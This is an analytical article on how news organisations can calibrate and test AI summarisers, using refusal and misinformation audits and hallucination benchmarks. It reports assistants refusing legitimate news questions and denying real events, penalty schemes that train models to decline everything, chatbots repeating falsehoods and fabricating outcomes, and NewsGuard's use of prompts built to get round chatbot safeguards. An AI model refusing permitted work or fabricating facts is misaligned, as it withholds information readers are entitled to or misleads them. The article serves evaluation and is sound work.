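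A newsroom can check calibration on its own material by recording the model's confidence in several hundred claims, having an editor verify them, and comparing each confidence level with the share of claims the editor confirms. It needs to ask the model how well the supplied passages establish each claim, because a model with a January 2026 cutoff may be almost certain that Daniel Hale is mayor of Port Ellery even if the passages don't show who is mayor.

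The risk of at least one error grows with the number of claims in a summary, so a threshold set for single claims does not hold the whole summary to the same level of risk.

Another objection is that many people prefer a doubtful answer to none. A reporter who is told that a court has probably ruled can call the court to check, so the lead is useful even if it is wrong. Companies appear to have moved in this direction. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in the year after August 2024 they made their chatbots respond to more prompts and gave them web access. Both changes made the chatbots more useful for some prompts but also led them to spread more misinformation.

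Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, which varies with the task and the model's users. They consider this impractical for general benchmarks and use somewhat arbitrary thresholds instead. A newsroom can set the penalty more easily because it knows the format and readership of each summary.

### Choices between stating and refusing

A summariser can change a claim as well as include it or leave it out, whereas an exam question allows only an answer or a blank. Suppose that on the afternoon of 21 October an official of the dockworkers' union writes online that the judge has blocked the Marsh Lane closure. No other source reports a ruling. The editor puts the chance that the official is right at 70%, which is below her threshold of 75%.

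| Treatment | Sentence | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| State it | "The court has blocked the closure." | Has a 30% chance of reporting a fabricated event |
| Attribute it | "A union official says the court has blocked the closure." | Readers may overlook who made the claim |
| Hedge it | "The court may have blocked the closure." | Gives no reason for the doubt |
| Say what is missing | "The newsroom has found no published decision." | Leaves out the only report of a ruling |
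| Omit it | None | Readers cannot tell that anything is missing |

Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful response that meets its confidence threshold. For the birthday, "some time in autumn" might qualify when "30 September" does not. In Port Ellery, the editor can be almost certain that the official made the claim, because she can read the post, so the attributed sentence meets the threshold even though the plain one does not. It is better still to mention the missing evidence too: "A union official says the court has blocked the closure, but the newsroom has found no published decision."

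When NPR and NewsGuard asked ChatGPT in a test how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, it answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. A reader learns more from this answer than from a refusal, including why the numbers are doubtful.

A caveat has to appear next to the claim it qualifies. Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France opened with the false claim, which it attributed to *Le Point*. The caveat that it could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph and at the end. Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but doubted that they excuse repeating the disinformation several times first.

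Leaving out an unsupported claim works well for minor details, such as a remark about step-free access. It is a poor choice for the outcome the reader came to find, because saying that the sources don't report it at least shows that the summariser looked.

Searching again may remove the need to decide whether to withhold a claim. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that chatbots usually do better when he tells them to look at the evidence and sources and answer a second time. This is one expert's experience, not a measured result, but a second search takes little effort compared with the harm of wrongly including or withholding a claim.

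### What assistants refuse to answer

Assistants have almost stopped declining questions about the news. In the EBU and BBC study, they refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in the BBC's first round. On the BBC's own questions, refusals fell from 13, 12 of them by Gemini, to one, by Copilot. A BBC journalist who reviewed one of Gemini's answers complained that it tried to fill the gap with explanation instead of giving a simple "we don't know".

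The subject of the question, rather than weak evidence, appears to have caused two of the refusals that the EBU and BBC describe. Copilot told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the Frosta case, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients in a small town, was "off-limits", although it had been one of Norway's biggest stories for at least a year. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Copilot said it would check and then produced nothing more. A confidence threshold would not prevent refusals like these.

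Counting refusals also misses answers that wrongly deny that evidence exists. Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had published nothing on why people hate Tesla, although it had relevant articles. A count of refusals would not include this answer, even though it withheld available information. The assistants that denied real events, such as the astronauts' long stay in space or the news of 2025, made a similar mistake.

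Perplexity made the opposite error for the Georgian broadcaster GPB. It found nothing on GPB's website about a Nazi salute by Musk and answered that, according to the site, he had not made one. A summary makes the same mistake if a search merely finds no ruling and the summary states that the court has not ruled.

### NewsGuard's count of refusals and falsehoods

A chatbot that declines to answer less often can spread more false claims. Each NewsGuard audit tests chatbots on ten false claims from the news, using three prompts per claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt that tries to get round the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). NewsGuard then records whether the chatbot repeated the claim, debunked it or gave no answer.

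The table combines NewsGuard's June 2025 audit with its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which compares two Augusts. The debunking rates for the two Augusts are 100% minus the rates for the other categories.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
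| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard calls the change between the two Augusts a structural trade-off. Chatbots that had cited their training cutoffs or declined sensitive topics began to search the web, and they sometimes treated unreliable sites as credible. The share of prompts that went unanswered fell by 31 percentage points, while the share that drew a repeated falsehood rose by 17 points and the share that drew a debunking rose by 14.

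The increase in falsehoods is only partly due to chatbots answering more prompts. The share of their answers that contained false claims also rose, from 26% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. The prompts they used to decline may have been the hardest, or web search may have exposed the models to more bad sources. These totals cannot separate the two explanations because chatbots started declining fewer prompts and using web search in the same period.

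NewsGuard also adds falsehoods and non-responses together into a "fail rate", which fell from 49% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, even though the rate of falsehoods nearly doubled. If repeating one falsehood does as much harm as *w* non-responses, the total harm per hundred prompts was 18*w* + 31 in August 2024 and 35*w* a year later. The second total is larger when *w* is above about 1.8, so the chatbots got worse if a repeated falsehood is at least twice as harmful as a non-response.

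The fail rate also has the flaw that Kalai and colleagues criticise, because it counts declining to answer and repeating a falsehood as equal failures, so a chatbot cannot raise its fail rate by guessing instead of declining. The separate figures for declining and repeating falsehoods are therefore more useful than the total.

Fewer refusals need not mean more falsehoods. The refusal rate and the rate of repeated falsehoods both fell between June and July 2025, though the selection of claims may have contributed. In August 2025, when chatbots answered practically everything, AdNews' *AI false information rate nearly doubles* (2025) reports that Claude repeated false claims in 10% of responses (three of 30) and Inflection's Pi in 57% (17 of 30). A chatbot that judges sources well can answer nearly every prompt and still repeat few falsehoods.

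The average had not clearly improved by January 2026, when NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that 11 chatbots repeated falsehoods more than 28% of the time on average. These rates do not describe ordinary news summaries, because most people do not write prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards.

### A test with only false stories

In the NPR and NewsGuard test of July 2026, which did not use malicious prompts, chatbots did not challenge the false story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). The first page of search results offered only false information on the story in 18 of 120 cases (15%). These counts come from Abu-Fadel (2026), *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, an account that AI drafted and she edited.

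The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories, and nearly a fifth of their answers were "muddled". NPR checked whether each answer opened by correcting the false story, analysed the story or its sources accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. A muddled answer met some of these conditions but not all.

NPR had no category for replies that declined to answer. A chatbot that replied only that it could not establish whether a story was true would fail the first condition and might fail all three, even though it had repeated nothing false. A publisher deciding how cautious its summariser should be would want such replies counted as abstentions, as in AbstentionBench.

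The test and NewsGuard's audits share a larger limitation for this purpose. Every story in the test was false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have had a perfect score. Chatbots do sometimes deny true events, as Gemini did when it denied that astronauts had been stuck in space, but neither test could detect such errors. Their results are evidence about repeated falsehoods but not about over-refusal.

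Search engines that show fewer AI summaries do not necessarily show better ones. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the queries, and most of those summaries failed to debunk the story. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating summaries for them. Withholding a summary removes its false statements, but also the chance to correct the story.

The amount of independent evidence may be a better guide to when a model should withhold a claim. Abu-Fadel describes research by Wack and others on false stories that had little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed but only 76% of the others, so they failed more than three times as often without a fact-check. An editor could reasonably demand more evidence for a surprising story that no independent source has examined.

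### Rewarding abstention in training

A developer could also use the threshold rule to train a model, by making the points the reward. But a penalty alone may just replace wrong answers with unnecessary refusals. Suppose a model would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but assigns the same confidence to every answer. It earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining. If it loses 1 point for a wrong answer, answering earns 0.2 points on average, so the model learns to answer everything and gets 40 wrong. If it loses 3 points, answering loses 0.6 points on average, so the model learns to decline all 100 questions, including the 60 it would have got right.

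The result is much better if the model can learn to recognise the questions it is likely to get wrong. Imagine that it would be right on 45 of 50 easy questions and 15 of 50 hard ones, and that it can tell the two groups apart. With a penalty of 3, it should answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones:

| Behaviour | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
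| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Declines only the hard questions | 45 | 5 | 15 |

Even then the model withholds 15 correct answers. A fall in wrong answers could come from better judgement about which answers to withhold, or from withholding more answers of every kind, so a report on such training needs to give both the number of wrong answers and the number of correct answers withheld.

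Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models adjust their behaviour to a stated threshold. They suggest checking by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds. A model that behaves as intended should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, and a larger share of its answers should be correct. If it withholds answers at random, that share will stay about the same.

For a summariser, the training questions also need to depend on the supplied documents. A model that learns not to answer obscure questions from memory might also decline to describe an obscure court case, even when the judgment is in its input. The reward should therefore favour abstention only when the documents are insufficient to support an answer, and penalise it when they are sufficient.

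### What developers and broadcasters ask for

Companies publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, but these general principles leave open much of the decision about when to withhold a claim. When NPR sought comment on its test, OpenAI pointed to its Model Spec, which calls for evidence-based information from reliable sources and emphasises the positions with the strongest scientific support. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the company designs Claude to give accurate and balanced information and to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict.

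In a summary about Port Ellery, a model following OpenAI's passage would give the court's record more weight than the union official's post. A model following Anthropic's description would also mention the disagreement if the city denied that there had been a ruling. The two approaches are compatible, but neither statement specifies how much evidence a claim needs or when withholding it would be a mistake.

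The EBU and BBC toolkit lists both an over-confident tone and the refusal of legitimate news questions as failures. It calls for assistants to convey the level of certainty that the facts warrant, and for safeguards that are "not too restrictive". Like the companies' statements, it gives no number for how many withheld facts are acceptable to prevent one invention, so each newsroom has to decide that for itself.

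### Putting a price on each error

To see how to make that decision, suppose a newsroom has its summariser report on 200 past events, using only the documents available on a particular day. The documents establish an outcome for 120 of the events but not for the other 80. The newsroom runs the test once with its current instruction and once with a stricter instruction to report an outcome only if a passage states it explicitly.

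| Error | Current instruction | Stricter instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricates an outcome (80 open events) | 24 | 4 |
| Withholds an outcome (120 settled events) | 3 | 18 |

The stricter instruction prevents 20 fabrications and causes the model to withhold 15 more settled outcomes. If *F* is the harm from one fabrication and *W* is the harm from one withheld outcome, the change pays when

20*F* > 15*W*, or *F* > 0.75*W*.

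A newsroom that considers a fabrication at least as bad as a withheld outcome should therefore adopt the stricter instruction.

The 0.75 here is a ratio of harms, not the confidence threshold in the earlier example. To convert one into the other, compare what the newsroom gains and loses by publishing a claim with probability *p*. Publishing avoids the harm *W* if the claim is true and causes the harm *F* if it is false, so publishing pays when

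*p* > *F*/(*F* + *W*).

The threshold is 0.75 if a fabrication is three times as harmful as a withheld outcome, and about 0.43 if it is three-quarters as harmful.

The newsroom should judge any further tightening by the additional errors it prevents and causes. Suppose an even stricter instruction reduced fabrications from four to two but raised withheld outcomes from 18 to 48. It would prevent two fabrications but withhold 30 more settled outcomes, so the change would be worthwhile only if one fabrication did more harm than 15 withheld outcomes. Comparing the strictest instruction with the original would hide this tradeoff, because the large gain from the first change would make the second look better than it is.

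Withholding an outcome also does less harm when the summary makes the omission clear. Readers who see "The judge ruled on 20 October, but the summary could not confirm the result" at least know to look further. "The judge has not ruled" misinforms them, so the newsroom should count such denials separately and may want to treat them as seriously as fabrications.

### News alerts and literature reviews

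A breaking-news alert has little room for attribution or doubt, and many people will read nothing else about the event. If it announces a ruling that the court has not made, a later correction may not reach all of them, whereas a second alert can report an omitted ruling an hour later. The mistake may also reduce trust in the publisher. The EBU and BBC cite BBC research in which 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

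An editor might therefore treat a fabricated court result in an alert as 20 times as harmful as a withheld one, which gives a threshold of about 0.95. The same ratio would be dangerous for an evacuation order, because people lose some time if they leave home over a false report but may be at risk if they never hear of a real order. It is better to attribute an early report of an evacuation order to a named official than to wait for confirmation.

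Readers expect a literature review to be reasonably complete. If it leaves out a settled result, such as a trial in which a drug caused harm, its overall conclusion may be wrong, and no second alert will correct it. A fabricated finding is also serious, because other researchers may rely on it. But a review has room to cite each source and explain any doubts, and its editors usually have more time to check. Editors might therefore treat a fabrication as only twice as harmful as an omission, which gives a threshold of two-thirds.

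The mix of open and settled outcomes matters as well. In the invented test, the stricter instruction lowered the fabrication rate from 30% to 5% of open events and raised the withholding rate from 2.5% to 15% of settled ones. If those rates stayed the same in other material, the break-even point would move a long way:

| Material (200 outcomes) | Fabrications prevented | Additional outcomes withheld | Stricter instruction pays if one fabrication is worse than |
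|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news: 160 open, 40 settled | 40 | 5 | 0.125 withheld outcomes |
| Invented test: 80 open, 120 settled | 20 | 15 | 0.75 withheld outcomes |
| Literature review: 20 open, 180 settled | 5 | 22.5 | 4.5 withheld outcomes |

The stricter instruction is right for the court alerts, where the editor's ratio of 20 is far above 0.125, but not for the literature review, where the ratio of 2 is below 4.5. An organisation that produces both should give the summariser a different instruction for each.

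## Testing whether a summariser has improved

To compare two instructions fairly by their error rates, the test needs both open events, which have no outcome yet, and settled ones. If it had only open events, a summariser that never reports an outcome would look perfect. The settled events should resemble the open ones as closely as possible.

### Cases in pairs

The simplest way to match them is to use the same event more than once, with documents that differ only in what they establish about the outcome. For Port Ellery, the sets could be these:

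| Documents supplied | Correct summary | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Report of the hearing, and the judgment | Gives the ruling | Calls the ruling unconfirmed |
| Report of the hearing only | States that the sources report no ruling | Invents a ruling, or states that there has been none |
| Report of the hearing, and the court's current list of pending cases | States that the court has not ruled | Invents a ruling |

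If the open and settled cases use different events, a model can score well without telling open cases from settled ones. For example, if every settled case were an election and every open one a lawsuit, a model that always reported an election result and never reported a court ruling would get full marks.

The newsroom should build such sets for events from before and after the model's training cutoff. If a court ruled on an older case in 2024 and the documents leave out the ruling, the model may supply it from memory. A grader who looks only for falsehoods would miss this error because the statement is true. With a case from after the cutoff, the model may mistake a real judgment in the documents for fiction.

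### Fictional events in NeoQA

Real events also become less useful as test material, because newer models are trained on reports of how they ended. Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *NEOQA* by giving GPT-4 Turbo weekly news quizzes without articles. The model did better on older questions, and its accuracy fell sharply for quizzes from around March 2023, several months before its stated cutoff.

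The NeoQA test uses invented news. GPT-4o wrote 15 timelines of ten events each, with 20 to 30 single-sentence facts per event. After each event it proposed several incompatible continuations, and the software picked one at random so that the story would not follow a real one. The researchers also checked the invented names against Wikipedia. GPT-4o then wrote 1,800 articles from chosen sets of facts. Since the researchers know which article contains which fact, they can remove exactly the evidence a question needs.

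In one timeline, an article reports that the blogger Selvia Renek published an investigation that spread under the hashtag #SourcingScandal. A second article reports that Renek doubted whether a certification programme was robust enough. One question asks what the person who wrote the #SourcingScandal investigation questioned about the programme. Without the first article, nothing connects Renek to the hashtag, so the right answer is "unanswerable". Other questions are unanswerable even with every article, either because they contain a false assumption or because they ask for a detail the articles don't give.

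Each question has seven options: the correct answer, five wrong ones and "unanswerable". The main test has 1,157 answerable cases and 4,802 unanswerable ones, so a program that always chose "unanswerable" would be right 81% of the time. To prevent this, the researchers combine the accuracy on answerable cases, *a*, with the accuracy on unanswerable ones, *u*:

score = 2*au* / (*a* + *u*)

A program scores 0 if it always chooses "unanswerable", which makes *a* = 0, or if it never chooses it. The table shows some of the results as percentages. The combined score also includes questions about lengths of time.

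| Model | Answerable, two facts needed | One or both facts missing | False assumption | Too specific | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 medium | 80 | 17 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76 | 45 | 43 | 33 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79 | 42 | 39 | 27 | 53 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (499 cases) | 88 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 42 |

On a test with only answerable questions, the first three models would have scored about the same and GPT-4 Turbo would have scored highest. Qwen2.5 32B would get about 48% on plain accuracy over all cases, far below the program that always refuses.

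The models had the most trouble when the articles contained the answer but not the information linking it to the question. In 70% to 91% of their errors on these cases, they gave the answer that would have been right with full evidence. A news summariser would make the same mistake if it found a judgment about an unnamed ferry terminal and assumed it concerned Marsh Lane.

Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. The smallest model, Phi3 mini, raised its combined score from 13 to 42, mainly by choosing "unanswerable" more often, but its accuracy on answerable two-fact questions fell from 80% to 54%. Adding irrelevant articles lowered every model's score, and the first 20 caused most of the drop.

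Although NeoQA's events are invented, GPT-4 Turbo answered 54% of a sample of two-fact questions correctly without any articles, when guessing among the four options would give 25%. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the model assigns the right option a higher probability because a similar model wrote the text. NeoQA also always offers "unanswerable" as an option, whereas a summariser has to recognise missing information without that prompt. Most of the models tested were small, and all are now old.

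### Events that never existed

Jung and Gonen invented only names for *PHANTOMBENCH* (June 2026). They recombined parts of real names and discarded any result that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). More than 62,000 names remained, including the "Polish Amarante municipal election" and the "Dock Hill miners' strike". Any answer that describes such an event as real is a fabrication, so the grader doesn't need a reference answer.

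How often models treated non-existent names as real depended heavily on the form of the question. Six widely used open models did so in 16.2% of cases when asked whether the name existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. With little reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B failed on 5% of questions about whether an event, work or place existed, but on 80% of questions about where it happened or was located. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 29% to 36% of questions about non-existent names, depending on the wording. A test of a summariser should therefore include requests that presuppose an event, such as "Summarise how the Dock Hill miners' strike ended".

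Testing only with non-existent names would favour a model that rejects every name. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had the lowest fabrication rates, at 7.3% and 9.1%, but they tended to decline more questions about common, real concepts. Jung and Gonen included real names to check for this, and a newsroom can do the same by pairing each invented strike with a real but little-known one.

A grader also has to check refusals for false claims. The researchers inspected 64 answers that declined to describe a non-existent concept, and 11 of them contained false information about something related.

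The models in these tests answered from memory. The researchers noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often correctly declined to answer, probably because the search found nothing. A few of the names may exist without appearing in the collection, which ends in 2023.

### Documents that provoke errors

Ordinary articles may be too easy to show a difference between two good summarisers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, September 2026) describes how to generate financial texts designed to cause particular mistakes. A language model writes a fictional document of about 500 words, together with a correct summary, a list of 8 to 15 key facts and a description of the traps.

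Test texts meant to provoke confusion about time present events out of order and include at least four or five dates, plans later deferred or reversed, and vague phrases such as "earlier this year". Those meant to provoke unsupported inference give figures that could support opposite conclusions, without stating a conclusion. Others use hedged claims, or vague references such as "a major US bank" that a model may replace with a name. Easy control texts contain four to six clear facts and no traps.

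The recipe adapts well to news. A Port Ellery version, for summarising on 7 October, could read:

> The council approved the closure of Marsh Lane in June. In August, 4% fewer passengers used the terminal than a year earlier. A contractor due to survey the pier in July did so on 2 September. Councillors have postponed a vote on a replacement bus from 9 September to 21 October.

A poor summary might attribute the fall in passengers to the closure decision, date the survey to July or report that councillors voted on 9 September. Because a model writes the documents, an editor should check the list of facts against the text before using it. The controls show whether a stricter instruction worsens summaries that were already good.

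Comparing several summaries of the same document is a poor way to find these errors. In 99% of the faulty cases in this collection, software judged all ten summaries to have the same meaning. The software compared overall similarity, so it may have missed a changed date or figure, but consistent summaries can still be wrong.

Error rates on such documents will be higher than on a normal day's news. These rates are useful for comparing two versions of a summariser, but not for telling readers how often it is wrong.

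### Public leaderboards

Two public rankings measure how faithfully models use a supplied document. Google DeepMind (2024), Google's AI laboratory, launched one of them, FACTS Grounding, with Google Research. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words) and must summarise it, rephrase it or answer a question about it. Several judge models score each answer, and the benchmark averages their scores. In September 2026, Google DeepMind still listed FACTS Grounding among its evaluations.

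Since December 2025, FACTS Grounding has been one of four parts of the FACTS suite. Cheng and colleagues report accuracy averaged over public and private examples, with 95% confidence intervals. Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with 68.8, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*. That figure also covers images, memory and web search, so it is not a score for summaries.

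Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs the other ranking. Each model summarises more than 7,700 private articles, with instructions to use only the passage and not to infer. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, scores every summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Refusals don't affect the hallucination rate, but Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised. Vectara doesn't report omitted facts, so a short, vague summary can score well.

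When the current version appeared in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* gives the last update as 11 May 2026. Outsiders cannot reproduce the results because the articles and the latest detector are private.

Vectara's researchers have themselves pointed to weaknesses in automatic detection. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, a method that gives a language-model judge examples of errors that people have marked. The researchers report that this substantially improves automatic evaluation, and use FaithJudge for a separate leaderboard.

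Both rankings leave out much of the work of summarising live news. The organisers choose the document, so the model never has to find the latest report, notice that a page is out of date or reject a hoax.

HalluHard, a test from Swiss and German researchers, shows that many errors remain even when a model can search the web. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that, on research questions, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%. The rate of claims that the sources did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. HalluHard consists of conversations on specialist subjects, so these are not rates for news summaries.

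Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a public, auditable test that puts daily questions to leading models. These questions are closer to live use than a fixed document is, but they don't test summaries. Benchmark results like these can help a newsroom choose which models to try, but it then has to test those models on its own material.

### What to count

An editor should list the key facts in each set of documents, and record whether the documents establish an outcome, before anyone reads the summaries. The graders can then count summaries with a fabricated event, fabricated events per claim, unsupported claims, settled outcomes withheld, and key facts omitted. For example, a newsroom might test 200 summaries, half of them about settled events, before and after changing an instruction.

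| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a fabricated event | 14 of 200 (7%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Fabricated events per claim | 16 of 1,600 (1%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Unsupported claims, including fabrications | 80 of 1,600 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Settled outcomes withheld | 3 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Key facts omitted | 250 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 |

The large apparent improvement in the first row comes from the model writing half as much. Its claims are no more reliable than before, and it leaves out far more. A newsroom that wanted shorter summaries might still accept the result, depending on how serious it considers each error.

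### Agreement between human raters

Software can grade most of the summaries, but two people should independently rate a sample without knowing which version of the summariser produced each one. Their ratings show how often the software is wrong and whether the definitions are clear enough to apply.

The raters' percentage agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose that each flags 10 of 200 claims and that they have five flags in common. They agree on those five and on 185 claims that neither flagged, which is 95% of the total. But two people who each flagged 5% of claims at random would agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

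κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The newsroom should publish kappa and the underlying counts, and have the raters discuss the ten claims that only one of them flagged.

NeoQA shows a similar gap. Three people checked 350 of its cases, and their majority verdict matched the answer key 94% of the time. But NeoQA reports only moderate agreement among the three, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.516. If people disagree this often about whether the evidence is sufficient, a one- or two-point difference between summarisers may depend on who did the grading.

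### How many clean summaries are enough

Finding no fabrication in 100 summaries does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, and one summary's errors don't affect another's, the chance of *n* clean summaries in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a summariser fabricates events in 3% of its summaries, the chance of finding no fabrications in 100 summaries is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, finding none in 100 is therefore compatible with a fabrication rate of up to about 3%. For *n* summaries without a fabrication, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on the rate of *p* ≈ 3/*n*. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, the newsroom needs about 300 summaries without a fabrication.

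A single fabrication changes the result considerably. The table gives the highest rate that remains compatible with each result, by the same standard.

| Fabrications found | In 100 summaries | In 300 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% |

With one fabrication, supporting a rate below 1% takes about 475 summaries.

These figures apply only to material like the test material. If 150 of the 300 events are open and the newsroom wants to know how often the model invents outcomes for open events, *n* is 150 and the limit is 2%. Ten summaries of each of 30 articles don't count as 300 independent summaries, because a model that misreads an article once will probably misread it again. If the graders miss one fabrication in five, the limit for 300 summaries that look clean rises to about 1.25%.

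To compare two versions, the newsroom should run both on the same cases and look at those where the result changed. Suppose a new instruction removes a fabrication from 12 summaries but adds one to 4 others. If the instruction had no real effect, chance would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the newsroom needs more cases before relying on it.

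### Changing one thing at a time

Each run should change only one instruction and keep the model version, settings and documents the same. If a developer repeats the date in the request and also forbids inference, a better score won't show which change helped, and one may even have done harm that the other concealed. If the system searches the web, the developer should save the search results and reuse them in each run. A separate test with live search can then show whether the system finds the right pages.

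The developer should also set the date explicitly and store it with the results, because a hidden date in the template can otherwise change overnight. The date has to fit the case, so a test of the Port Ellery summary for 7 October should use 7 October even if the newsroom runs it in December.

The same system can give different answers on different days, a problem Full Fact named in the title of its first report. The newsroom should run each case several times and report the range as well as the average. A difference in results between two instructions means little if it is smaller than the difference between two runs of the same instruction.

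Repeatedly adjusting an instruction to fix failures in the test will also make the system look better than it is. Glockner and colleagues used three of their timelines to choose prompts and kept the other twelve for the final test. A newsroom can do the same by setting aside cases that nobody looks at while writing instructions.

When a newsroom switches to a new model, it needs to repeat all its tests, even for instructions that worked with the old one. The new model's training cutoff will probably be later, so its training data will cover some events that the old model's didn't. The newsroom needs to relabel the test cases about those events and add cases about newer ones. It should keep the old cases too, because they show whether the new model fills gaps in the documents with outcomes from its training data.
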